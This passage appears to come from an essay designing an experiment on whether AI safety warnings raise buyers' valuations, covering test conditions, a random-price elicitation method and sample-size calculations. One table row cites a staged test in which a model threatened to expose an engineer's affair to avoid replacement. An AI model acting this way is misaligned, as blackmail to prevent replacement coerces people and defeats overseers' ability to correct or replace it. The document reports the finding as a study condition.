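|---|---|
| Neither | Neutral text of equal length, such as billing terms |
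| Capability finding, as a danger | The model found serious flaws in widely used software, and the developer warns that attackers could exploit this ability |
| The same capability, as a feature | The model found the same flaws, and the developer offers it as a tool for repairing them |
| Misbehaviour finding | In a staged test, the model threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid replacement |

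The feature group is necessary because a capability finding contains both news about the model and a warning. Without that group, researchers couldn't tell whether the news or the warning had influenced buyers. They could keep every paragraph true by using a real model whose system card contained both kinds of finding and withholding its name. Afterwards, every participant should read all four paragraphs.

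The buyers would rate the model's power and its safety from 1 to 7 and state the most they would pay for a month's access. To get honest answers to the last question, the researchers could give each buyer a budget and have a computer draw a price at random. Buyers whose stated maximum is at least that price would get the subscription at that price, and the others would keep the money. The stated maximum determines whether people buy but not what they pay, so they have no reason to misstate it.

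If the marketing claim is right, the danger group should offer a higher price than the feature group. If both offered the same price, above the neutral group's, that would mean the ability raises the price and the warning adds nothing, much as the comparison between CrowdStrike's falls in February and April suggested. If the misbehaviour group thought the model more powerful but offered less for it, the critics would be right that warnings make a model seem more powerful but wrong that they help sell it.

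To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d between two groups, the researchers would need about 15.7 / d² people in each. An effect of 0.15 requires about 700, the number that Ibrahim and colleagues recruited per group. Steinhart's results make it worth questioning half the buyers immediately and the other half two weeks later, which doubles the number of groups from four to eight and brings the total to about 5,600 people. Business buyers are scarce and expensive to recruit, so a more realistic test would have about 1,400 people and could detect only effects of 0.3 or more.

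Everyone in this experiment would read about the model, so it couldn't measure how many customers first hear of a model through a frightening headline. A separate stage could let people choose articles from a page of headlines and ask them a week later which AI models they remembered. The researchers could also show the same descriptions to fund managers and ask them to guess what the buyers offered. Comparing the guesses with the real offers would show whether investors overestimate how much warnings raise buyers' offers.
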